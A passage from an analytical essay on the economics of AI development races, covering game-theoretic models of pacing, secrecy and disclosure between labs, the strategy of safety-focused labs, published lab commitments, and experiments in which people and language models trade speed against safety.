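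That is still too late for the two labs together. Their joint profits grow by only 5 percent a year, so they would do best to stop when the hazard reaches 5 percent, after 4.6 years. The extra 3.5 years carry a 22 percent chance of disaster, even though each lab sees everything the other does.

The result also depends on the danger ending when the labs stop. If they instead have to live permanently with the hazard they have reached, a lab stops when the growth of the hazard, rather than its level, outweighs the benefit of further progress. In the example, the labs stop after 8.0 years under either assumption. Adding a constant 2 percentage points to the hazard shortens the race to 6.9 years if stopping ends the danger, but lengthens it to 9.0 years if the danger persists. The race lasts longer in the second case because labs that already face a severe permanent risk have less of a future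 to protect.

### When progress is hidden

The analysis so far assumes that each lab sees the other's speed immediately. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also considers labs that develop models internally and deploy them after a fixed lag. In this case, a new model earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only when it is deployed.

Suppose both labs are pacing and one secretly starts to race. Its rival keeps pacing until it sees the first unexpectedly strong model, and then races too. By then the first lab has a lead that its rival can never close. With a lag of two years and a safety speed of 0.5, the lead equals one year of full-speed work.

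At a hazard of 0.03 and a lag of L years, this plan is worth

18.2 − 5.7 × exp(−0.055L).

Racing while the rival paces is worth 12.5, the same as joint racing, if the rival finds out immediately, and 18.2 if it never does. Joint pacing is worth 13.3, so a lab does better by racing if the rival takes more than 2.9 years to find out. Joint pacing is then not an equilibrium, although both labs still prefer it to joint racing.

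Pacing can survive a lag of up to about six months at a hazard of 0.026 and 11 years at 0.04. At 0.05 or more, it survives any lag because a lab wouldn't want to leave the threshold even if its rival never responded. Joint racing from a level start is also an equilibrium at every lag.

In this example, secrecy makes pacing only slightly harder. A one-year lag raises the hazard at which pacing becomes possible from 0.025 to about 0.027. The effect is small partly because profits grow slowly. If every rate, including the hazard, were ten times as high, the limit of 2.9 years would shrink to three and a half months, which is short enough to matter for a lab that tests a model internally before releasing it.

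The model also assumes that a system harms nobody while it is hidden. If training a system or using it internally is dangerous, a lab that races in secret exposes both labs to that danger before its rival can respond.

### Doubt about whether a rival will ever stop

*Racing to Ruin* considers a different kind of delay, in which a lab learns only after a random time that its rival has stopped. With the same profit and discount rates and a constant hazard of 12 percent a year, both labs would want to stop immediately if they could do it together. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if the news takes more than seven years to arrive on average. If the average delay is shorter, the labs eventually stop in every equilibrium, though each would prefer the other to stop first.

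Mistrust is a bigger obstacle. Suppose each lab thinks its rival might be a type that never stops, and news takes a year on average to arrive. If each lab puts the chance that its rival is rational below 44 percent, neither lab stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is eventually certain. If each puts it at 80 percent, two labs that are in fact rational race forever at most 4 percent of the time.

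When trust is low, faster news about whether a rival has stopped can make it harder for labs to slow down together. Labs can stop in two ways. One lab can stop first and hope that its rival follows, which is more attractive when the rival will find out quickly. Or both can stop on a date they both expect. On that date, each lab is tempted to keep racing until it has confirmed that the other stopped, and faster news strengthens this temptation because confirmation takes less time.

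Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a very high hazard of 1 per year, in which each lab puts the chance that its rival is rational at about 8 percent. If news takes more than 2.3 years to arrive on average, stopping together is an equilibrium. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, the labs race to disaster in every equilibrium. A lab benefits from stopping first only if news takes less than seven months.

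The rival that never stops may be acting rationally. In the pacing example, a lab that estimates the hazard at 0.01 expects a payoff of at least 16.7 from racing, whatever its rival does, and only 13.3 from joint pacing. It will race even if its rival estimates the hazard at 0.04 and is willing to pace. Two labs may fail to slow down because they disagree about the danger, and better monitoring of each other's progress wouldn't fix that.

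### When knowing more about a rival raises the risk

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that labs could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that such information can instead make a race more dangerous.

*Racing to the Precipice* models a race in which each team gives up safety to gain speed. An extension of the model applies it to two states and adds luck, so the state with the better performance is more likely, but not certain, to win. How much a lead helps depends on the race's decisiveness, m. If m is 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives it a 95 percent chance.

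As in the original model, states that learn each other's capabilities cut safety sharply if those capabilities turn out to be close. If they are far apart, the weaker state has little to gain by cutting safety, and the stronger one can be careful and still expect to win. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, and each state considers a rival's success almost as bad as a disaster (an enmity of 0.9), a state with a capability lead of 0.1 makes its system only 11 percent likely to be safe. With a lead of 0.9, it makes the system completely safe.

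Which effect is stronger depends on m. In the main numerical example, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is higher. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and rises near the end. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, American planners could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take.

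They also describe historical cases. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile program, and the United States, believing it was behind, built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Sputnik's launch, by contrast, made it public that the two countries were close in space technology, and the United States sped up its own satellite program. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it well. The missile race in particular is evidence that a country built weapons faster, not that it gave up safety to do so.

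The two models give different results for close rivals because they allow different responses. The states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model choose their safety once, so a state that learns it has a close rival can only try harder to win. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a lab that sees its rival slow down can slow down too, and this is easier when the two are close. Disclosure is therefore more likely to help when the hazard is high enough that both labs prefer to slow down and each can respond quickly to the other. It is more likely to do harm when the labs are racing anyway and a small lead would decide the winner.

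To keep pacing, a lab needs to know whether its rival has gone faster than the safety threshold allows. It doesn't need to know exactly how the rival's best model compares with its own, which is the information that leads close rivals to cut safety. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, could track progress inside the labs. The evaluator could report only whether each lab was within the limit. Two labs right at the limit could still work out that they were level, but by then each would also know that the other was pacing.

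## What one careful lab can change

A safety-focused lab can act without waiting for an agreement. It can slow down regardless of what its rivals do, promise to slow down if they do, or stay out of the race. It can also race at full speed and hope to do more good at the frontier than harm by adding to the competition. The effect of each choice depends on why the other labs are hurrying.

### Why racing labs hurry

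Gan models a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs puts a fixed share of its compute into capability research and 5 percent into safety research, and serves customers with the rest. More capability research brings a lab to the end of the period sooner, but with less safety knowledge. Its payoff is

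exp(−H) × exp(−rT) × (B + pΠ).

- H is the cumulative hazard, to which each lab's system contributes a third when all go at the same speed. The chance that no lab causes a catastrophe is exp(−H), and a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three payoffs.
- r is the discount rate, 0.25 percent a month, and T is the month in which the lab arrives.
- B is what the lab is worth without the prize for commercial leadership.
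- Π is that prize, which Gan sets at three times B, and p is the lab's chance of winning it.

When three labs are level, each has a one-in-three chance of winning the prize, so each is worth 2B if nothing goes wrong. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

If one of these labs could arrive a month earlier, it would save 0.25 percent in discounting. Its chance of winning would also rise from 33.3 to about 35 percent, which adds 0.05B, or 2.5 percent, to a stake of 2B. The lab will therefore accept a month's delay only if it gains at least 2.75 percent in safety. Its delay makes all three labs safer, but it counts only the benefit to itself, so it needs a hazard reduction of about 8.3 percent a month, three times what the labs would need if they faced the same loss and decided together.

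Of this 8.3 percent, discounting accounts for 0.25, the uncounted benefit to other labs for 0.50, and the contest for the prize for 7.5. Gan compares three situations:

| | Reduction in hazard needed to accept a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for all three labs | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
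| Labs decide separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Labs race for the prize | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

These figures describe a scenario. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and isn't an estimate of the real risk. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest at 7.5 percent because that value produces this share. If the chance of catastrophe in the race is 25 percent instead of 75, the 8.3 percent falls to 1.7.

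The contest's share of the risk reduction also depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction a common rule achieves. But if each lab first counts the full hazard its own research adds, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The two causes reinforce each other because a lab that ignores most of the hazard is also easier to tempt with a prize. Averaged over the two orders, the contest's share is 65 percent, or 44 percent in the lower-risk scenario. Gan's case that the prize is the main cause of racing therefore holds only if the danger is very high.

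### If one lab holds back alone

Now let one lab commit to a slower pace while the other two choose their best responses:

| Research share of the lab that holds back | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if the same limit binds all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In each case, the lone lab achieves 27 to 30 percent of what a common rule would. Most of that effect comes directly from the lab's own change. If the rivals had ignored a lab that cut its research to 0.06 percent and had stayed at 50 percent, the chance of catastrophe would still have fallen to about 61 percent, because one of the three systems would have become much safer.

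When one lab slows down, its rivals may slow down too or speed up. Each rival now has a better chance of winning, which makes a further month's lead worth more because the contest is closer to an even one between two labs. This encourages rivals to speed up. But a lab that is more likely to win also has more to lose in a catastrophe, which encourages it to slow down, especially when the prize is large. Gan finds that after a small cut in speed by one of N labs, the others slow down if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2) and speed up if it is smaller. The cutoff is 0 for two labs, 3 for three and 8 for four. In Gan's example, Π/B equals the cutoff, so the rivals don't respond to a small cut, though they do respond to a large one.

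Gan's formulas also show what happens if a second lab joins the first. The payoffs here are relative to 100 for each lab in a full race:

| Labs that hold to 0.06% | Research share of the others | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff to a lab that holds back | Payoff to a lab that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% | – | 100 |
| One | 35% | 57% | 80 | 210 |
| Two | about 4% | about 17% | 175 | 570 |
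| All three | – | 6% | 330 | – |

When one of three labs holds back, the danger falls only a little, mainly because the other two are still racing each other. A second lab holding back reduces the danger more than twice as much as the first did, because the remaining lab has no rival left to beat and slows down for its own safety.

Whatever the others do, though, a lab that cares only about its own payoff does better by racing. That makes this version of the race a prisoner's dilemma, as in the Axios headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The argument in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* doesn't apply here, because in Gan's model a lab that races alone faces fairly low risk and is almost sure to win the prize.

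A safety-focused lab also cares about harm to the public. If it holds to 0.06 percent, it gives up a fifth of its own payoff and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points. This is worthwhile if the lab values the harm to everyone else at more than about a quarter of the lab's own worth, and a real catastrophe would be far worse than that. So in this scenario, a lab that counts harm to the public needs some other reason to race.

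Gan assumes that a lab keeps all of B even if it arrives four years after its rivals. A real lab that far behind would probably lose most of its customers while still owing money for its data centers, so holding back could put it out of business.

### If only the most reckless lab matters

Gan adds up the hazards from the different labs, so one lab's restraint always removes some danger. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) assumes that the danger depends only on the least restricted system. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its version of a technology. Looser restrictions make a player more likely to win, but if any version crosses an unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe.

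If the danger depends only on the least strict player, any stricter player can relax a little and improve its chances of winning without adding danger, so in equilibrium all players choose the same restrictions. The player that most wants to win determines how strict these can be, because it is the first to be tempted to loosen them. Replacing one lab with a more careful one changes nothing unless the replaced lab was the one that most wanted to win.

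Polborn also finds that extra competitors make the race less reckless, since a small advantage is less likely to decide a contest among many. A race between two would therefore be the most dangerous. But this holds only if the most reckless player values winning less than it fears a catastrophe. If it values winning more, Polborn's own condition implies that three players are more dangerous than two.

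Which model fits better depends on the kind of failure. If every lab's system becomes uncontrollable at about the same level of capability, whether there is a disaster depends on the most advanced one, as Polborn assumes. If each system could fail in its own way, every lab adds some risk and Gan's sum is more realistic.

### Adding a lab to the race

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and the first AGI to arrive is more dangerous.

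Above a critical market size, the firms race even though they expect a loss, for much the same reason that Tan's labs deploy at an expected loss. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists, explains in UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it takes part. Suppose a safe system is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe costs every firm 100, and the winner's system has a 60 percent chance of causing one. Winning is then worth 40 − 60, or −20. But a firm that stays out while others race expects to lose 60. If it enters with a one-in-three chance of winning, it expects to lose only about 47.

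The critical size also matters for policy because extra resources for each firm always bring AGI forward, but make it safer on one side of that size and more dangerous on the other. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources are more likely to help when there are few firms, which can then invest in safety as well as speed.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can sometimes help, even though it adds a competitor. It could do so by making losing less bad for a private firm. In the example, a private firm expects a payoff of −20 if it wins and −60 if another private firm wins, so it hurries. If its only serious competitor were a public project with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, losing would be worth −10, and the firm would rather lose than win. A trusted private lab could have the same effect. But this works only if the rival agrees that the other system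 is safer, and a firm that cared much more about the prize would race anyway.

The same economists find that a firm can slow its rivals by credibly committing to a safer pace. Gan's cutoff suggests this works best when the prize is large and there are few labs.

We can also use Gan's model to estimate how adding a third lab to a race between two changes the risk. Suppose each lab's system is equally dangerous however many labs there are. Two labs would then use about 35 percent of their compute for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 56 percent. A third lab that races like the others raises that chance to 75 percent, while one that does almost no capability research raises it to 57 percent. So a third lab can only increase the risk, unless it changes something else.

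A safety-focused lab could help every lab learn about safety faster. If its published findings made all three labs learn 50 percent faster, a three-lab race would carry a 59 percent risk, still slightly more than if the safety-focused lab had never existed. If the labs learned twice as fast, the risk would be 44 percent. The racing labs would also speed up as development became safer, which would cancel part of the benefit. A safety-focused lab that races at full speed therefore has to be an exceptionally good source of safety research to offset the risk it adds.

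This calculation assumes that the careful lab's people and money would otherwise have stayed out of AI. If they would have gone to another racing lab instead, there would be three labs either way, and the careful lab looks much better in the comparison.

### The argument over safety-focused labs

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made the best-known case for joining the race. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave its development to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic aims to build AI carefully and succeed commercially so that other companies have to compete on safety too, which Amodei calls a "race to the top".

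Amodei also argues in the essay that people studying safety need access to models near the frontier. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could have learned little about controlling dangerous AI from the models of the time, but they can learn much more from current ones. However, he also proposes giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. If that works, researchers could study frontier models without building a competing one.

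The third reason is to build the system first, if somebody is certain to build it. This reason depends on Tan's saviour premium, which several labs can claim at once.

The critics mostly doubt that a company can restrain a race it is competing in. Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Anthropic was then winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei's worries were not strong enough to delay that sale, and concludes that nobody should rely on the industry to control itself.

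Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, goes further and calls the slowdown a moat, a barrier that protects the companies already ahead. Trent also describes the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who said the people building these AI systems sincerely believe the systems could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance above 10 percent within ten years.

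A lab that stays in a race it believes to be that dangerous isn't necessarily hypocritical, since Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict this behavior above a critical market size. Its calls for regulation aren't necessarily a trick either, because in their model a firm can sincerely want a rule that relieves it of the pressure to cut safety. But we can infer very little about a lab's motives from its support for a common rule. In Gan's example, such a rule more than triples the payoff of a lab that cares only about profit, so even the most commercial lab should want one.

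A safety-focused lab that does well can also speed up its rivals, as a short head start did in the earlier release example. The lab's influence has to outweigh that effect. Amodei published his essay on September 12, 2026, and within hours the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, endorsed it, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceX had not joined earlier industry calls for a slowdown. The leaders of rival labs might have paid less attention to someone outside the industry. But an endorsement takes little effort, so this is better evidence that they listen to a frontier lab than that they change what their own labs do.

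### What the labs have promised

A lab describes its strategy when it promises in writing what it will do if certain things happen. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

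OpenAI's promise is that, as a follower, it would let a sufficiently safe leader win. A leader that believes this can take more time, because one of its rivals will drop out instead of overtaking it. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether the leader was safe enough, and a lab that considers itself the safest will never find a leader that qualifies. A commercial lab would also want to break the promise when the time came, since keeping it means giving up any remaining chance of winning. Euronews (2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 leave the promise out.

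In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became too dangerous for its existing safeguards, largely regardless of what its rivals did. It revised the policy in February 2026 and now promises to delay development if it judges both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

The old promise was close to unconditional restraint, which puts a lab at the greatest disadvantage when its rivals keep going. The new one reduces that disadvantage but applies only while the lab is ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, by contrast, the leader keeps holding back after the follower catches up, which gives the follower a reason to stop racing. The follower loses that reason if the former leader is free to race as soon as the two are level.

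OpenAI's old promise and Anthropic's new one would complement each other, and neither has much effect alone. A leader that slows down when the danger is high needs a follower that won't use the time to overtake it.

Other clauses let a lab relax its safeguards if a rival releases a risky system first. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment, and it would keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

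The usual defense of such a clause is that the rival has already created the danger. This is correct in Polborn's model, where only the least restricted system matters, but not in Gan's, where a second unsafe system adds risk.

The clause could also discourage a rival from cutting safeguards, since the rival would gain less by doing so. In that respect it resembles the threat that supports joint pacing. But a rival that expects most of its reward from being first won't mind if others match it later. The lab also has to detect the rival's lapse correctly, because a false alarm would start the race that the clause was meant to prevent.

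### Slowing down if others do

By the summer of 2026, most of what the labs said about speed was conditional. In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help develop the means to slow AI down if that became necessary. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026). The statement didn't call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. Its premise was that no company or country could slow AI down alone. OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company, saying that the world might need to pace AI at some point, as quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

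Conditional restraint is more attractive to a lab than slowing down alone. In Gan's example, a lab that slows down alone sees its payoff fall from 100 to 80. A lab that offers to slow down only if the others do stays at 100 if they refuse and gets 330 if they accept. The weakness of the offer is that a lab with no intention of slowing down can make it too, since making it doesn't lower a lab's payoff.

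Even if all three labs agree to hold to 0.06 percent research, a lab that secretly goes up to about 4 percent gets 570 instead of 330. The agreement fails in Gan's model because the labs set their speeds only once, so the others can't punish a lab that cheats. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, labs can respond to cheating, so they can keep such an agreement if the danger is high enough and they notice the cheating soon enough.

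Amodei's September plan separates unconditional promises from conditional ones. Amodei committed Anthropic unconditionally to hosting outside evaluators, who would check its safety practices and report incidents. Limits on speed come in the second step, which needs coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third, which needs agreement with authoritarian governments. This order is sensible if the purpose is to make conditional restraint possible. Allowing inspections gives rivals much less of an advantage than slowing down would, and it could shorten the time a lab can race in secret.

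Karpf objects that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, matter only because a government can punish the bank. An evaluator has no such power. The threat that rivals will speed up again could replace a government penalty, but only if the evaluator reports on speed and the rivals hear about it. The White House accord of late September provides for outside safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so in Gan's model it wouldn't slow the race.

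David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know they only wanted votes or regulation that favored them. Berkowitz describes this as part of a wider objection that slowing down would let foreign adversaries catch up.

The dare is harder to dismiss than the labs' statements about acting alone imply, because two labs could hold back together. In Gan's three-lab example, two labs that do so each get 175, well above the 100 they get by racing, even if the third never joins them. Each would still rather race while the other holds back, so they would have to monitor each other. Most of the gain comes from raising the chance of survival from 25 to 83 percent, so it would be far smaller if the true danger were lower. With more than three labs at the frontier, two that slowed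 down would leave several others racing.

Labs that agree in principle still have to agree on numbers. Four days after Amodei's essay, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that putting the agreement into practice would be harder. In late November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, while defending commercial competition as a source of progress. Labs can compete on products and still limit their speed, but most of Gan's 8.3 percent would remain under a standard that left them free to race for the next capability.

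Labs that offer to slow down are also constrained by rivals that haven't. Amodei accepts that companies in democratic countries can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects, or those projects will pull ahead. But the benefit he hopes for depends on an extra year or two of safety work, and slowing down within democracies can't provide that much time if the lead is only six months.

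## Evidence from experiments, other industries and AI labs

It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a lab released a system early because of its rivals, since nobody can observe when it would have released the system without them. Researchers can observe both cases in an experiment by giving people the same opportunity with and without rivals. *Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2010) reports such an experiment, using an irreversible investment whose value changes unpredictably, as in McDonald and Siegel's model.

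### Investing with and without rivals

In the 2008 version of *Preemption Games*, 72 students watched the value of a project move on a screen. It started at 50 and rose or fell by 3 percent five times a second, tending slightly upward. At each step the project also had a small chance of disappearing. Each student had a private cost between 50 and 80, could invest whenever the value was above that cost, and earned the difference. The students played 10 rounds alone, then 25 rounds in groups of three in which only the first to invest earned anything, then another 10 alone.

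There were two settings, which differed in how fast the value tended to rise and how likely the project was to disappear:

| | Less reason to wait | More reason to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Best value at which to invest alone | 1.5 times cost | 1.8 times cost |
| Median value at investment, alone | about 80 | about 87 |
| Median value at investment, with two rivals | 66–67 | 66–67 |

In theory, a student who plays alone and has a cost of 50 should wait to invest until the project is worth 75 or 90, depending on the setting. With two rivals, the same student should invest by the time it is worth 60. The students did invest much earlier when they had rivals. The setting made a difference when they played alone but had no clear effect when they played against rivals.

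The student with the lowest investment cost in a group won about 80 percent of the time, while the student with the highest cost won less than 5 percent of the time. This outcome was efficient in the experiment, where investing harmed nobody. In a race between AI labs, a lab that ignores harm to others has a lower private cost of releasing, so the same tendency would favor the less careful lab.

Two results fit the theory less well. Students who played alone usually invested earlier than they should have, so investing early isn't by itself evidence of preemption. When students had rivals, they at first waited for a profit of 7 or 8 points, but they lowered that threshold by 0.1 to 0.2 points a round. By the last round with rivals, it had fallen by roughly two fifths in one setting and two thirds in the other. In equilibrium it would have stayed the same, so people may race harder as they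 gain experience.

These students had a stronger reason to hurry than most AI labs do, because second place was worth nothing. They also only learned what their rivals had done after each round, so they couldn't respond as labs can. The experiment shows that people react strongly to the threat of preemption when the loser gets nothing, but it didn't test how they would react to losing 10 percent of a market.

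### Choosing between speed and safety

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) gave people a choice closer to the one a lab faces. They recruited participants online, had them play rival technology companies in pairs, and analyzed the choices of 338 of them.

In each round, each player chooses Safe, which moves them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moves them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earns 2.4 instead of 1 in that round if the rival chooses Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chooses Unsafe. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, worth £2, and players who tie split it.

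The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything, including the prize. The chance of a setback is the share of the winner's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, participants chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time whether the maximum was 60 or 90 percent. Before collecting any data, the researchers had predicted that the 90 percent group would choose it less often. They later added a 10 percent group, which chose it 64 percent of the time. Participants' attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured with a choice among six gambles, didn't predict how they played.

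This doesn't mean that people ignore risk, because the payoffs give them a reason to choose Unsafe occasionally at any of these levels. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the average length, and both players always choose Safe. Each earns 59. If one of them had chosen Unsafe just once, and the rival hadn't responded, that player would have won the whole prize and faced only a ninth of the maximum risk:

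| Maximum risk | Expected payoff from one Unsafe choice | Expected payoff from choosing Unsafe every time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 103 | 49 |
| 90% | 99 | 12 |

A player who wants to win by a small margin therefore has almost as much reason to choose Unsafe once when the maximum is 90 percent as when it is 10 percent. Only the payoff from choosing Unsafe throughout depends heavily on the maximum. In an AI race, a penalty that grows with the number of shortcuts a lab takes might do little to deter the first.

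The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people tended to copy their rivals. In one analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 70 percent. But some of this association may exist because some pairs were more reckless than others throughout. When Fernández Domingos and Han allowed for this, the association fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant at the usual level.

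The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title implies. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely significant, and was no longer significant when the analysis left out the player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was small and in the opposite direction.

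The experiment also had no version without a rival. The Unsafe option earned participants more in every round whatever the rival did, so some might have chosen it for that reason alone. Because a setback hurt only the winner, the game left out the shared harm that produces the results in Tan's model.

### The same race with language models

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the two-player race with seven language models, most of them small or inexpensive ones, each playing against copies of itself. They compared the first five rounds with those of the human participants, and then looked for what best predicted an Unsafe choice in later rounds:

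| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Best predictor of later Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Position in the race |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last choice |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Level of risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| Humans | 56% | Rival's last choice |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Level of risk |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Level of risk |

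The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as the humans but behaved quite differently, so a matching average doesn't make a model a good stand-in for people. Claude Opus 5 responded to risk much more sharply than people did, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent.

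The models' choices also depended heavily on their instructions. Pham and colleagues varied how the instructions described the company's executive, from cautious to willing to take risks. Among the models they tested this way, switching from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

It is also unclear whether the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this only on another model, Qwen2.5-7B. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of those about how a move would change the race and 17 percent of those about expected payoffs. The results of the game therefore don't show how the people who run AI labs would behave. They do suggest that if a lab asked a model for advice on when to release, the wording of the request could affect the answer more than the risk did.

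### Hospitals, theaters and biologists

Besides preemption, competition can change a firm's timing through business stealing, the economists' term for adopting a technology to take customers from rivals.

Schmidt-Dengler (2006), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption: The Case of MRI*, estimates the effects of business stealing and preemption on when American hospitals bought MRI scanners. The study estimates hospitals' costs and profits from differences in purchase dates, number of competitors and demand, then calculates what would have happened without each effect. Competition substantially changed the timing of purchases and the industry's profits, mostly through business stealing. Preemption accounted for a "significant but small share".

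Preemption can change timing a lot even when it causes only a small share of the lost profit. In the earlier example based on Fudenberg and Tirole's model, two firms that cooperated fully would have only one of them adopt, in year 15, and would earn 88.8 together. If they compete but commit to their dates, the first firm still adopts in year 15, the second adopts in year 26.5, and they earn 64.1. If they can respond to each other, the first adoption happens in year 7.2, and they earn 56.5. Preemption therefore causes about a quarter of the lost profit but all of the roughly eight-year change in the first adoption date. For AI, that date may matter more to the public than the labs' profits do.

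The hospital results depend on the model being right about how hospitals compete, because nobody observed the same hospitals without rivals. *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion* looks for more direct evidence of preemption in the American drive-in theater market between 1945 and 1957. Opening early can deter a competitor only if the competitor is undecided. A small town will support at most one theater, and a large city will attract several regardless of what the first one does. Preemption should therefore matter most in markets of intermediate size.

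The data fit this prediction. Preemption increased the number of early theaters by up to 50 percent in mid-size markets, but didn't change the long-run number. Growing demand alone would not easily explain this pattern, since it should lead to more early theaters in large markets than in mid-size ones.

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measures whether hurrying made the product worse, which the two studies above do not. It covers structural biology, where scientists work out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, and the first to publish gets most of the credit. Researchers deposit their results in a public database that includes objective measures of each structure's quality.

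Hill and Stein find that the most promising projects attracted more competitors, were finished faster and produced lower-quality structures. Promising projects might also be harder, so Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. Among those scientists, quality fell less as a project's promise rose, which suggests that the race caused at least part of the decline.

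Of these three cases, structural biology is probably the closest to an AI lab's decision about how long to test a system. But a lab may not be able to reverse the harm from a poor release, whereas a second team can redo a poor protein structure.

### What AI labs have done

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but didn't release it at first. The company explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it chose to use the model for safety research, and that it began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Anthropic released Claude on March 14, 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4.

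This fits the release example, in which a safety-focused lab lets a commercial rival go first and follows later. But Anthropic may have had other reasons to wait. It was about a year old and had no product, and before ChatGPT nobody knew how many people wanted a chatbot. If the first-mover advantage looked small, a purely commercial lab might have waited too. The safety explanation also comes from Anthropic, which published it around the time it started selling Claude.

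OpenAI's "Code Red" memo of December 2025 is a common example of racing. Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, Sam Altman sent the memo about two weeks later, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the extra resources had helped but weren't the reason the model came out that week.

The memo is good evidence that a rival's release changed OpenAI's priorities, but weaker evidence of preemption, because Google had already released its model. It fits ordinary competition for users better, although OpenAI may also have been trying to lead the next generation of models.

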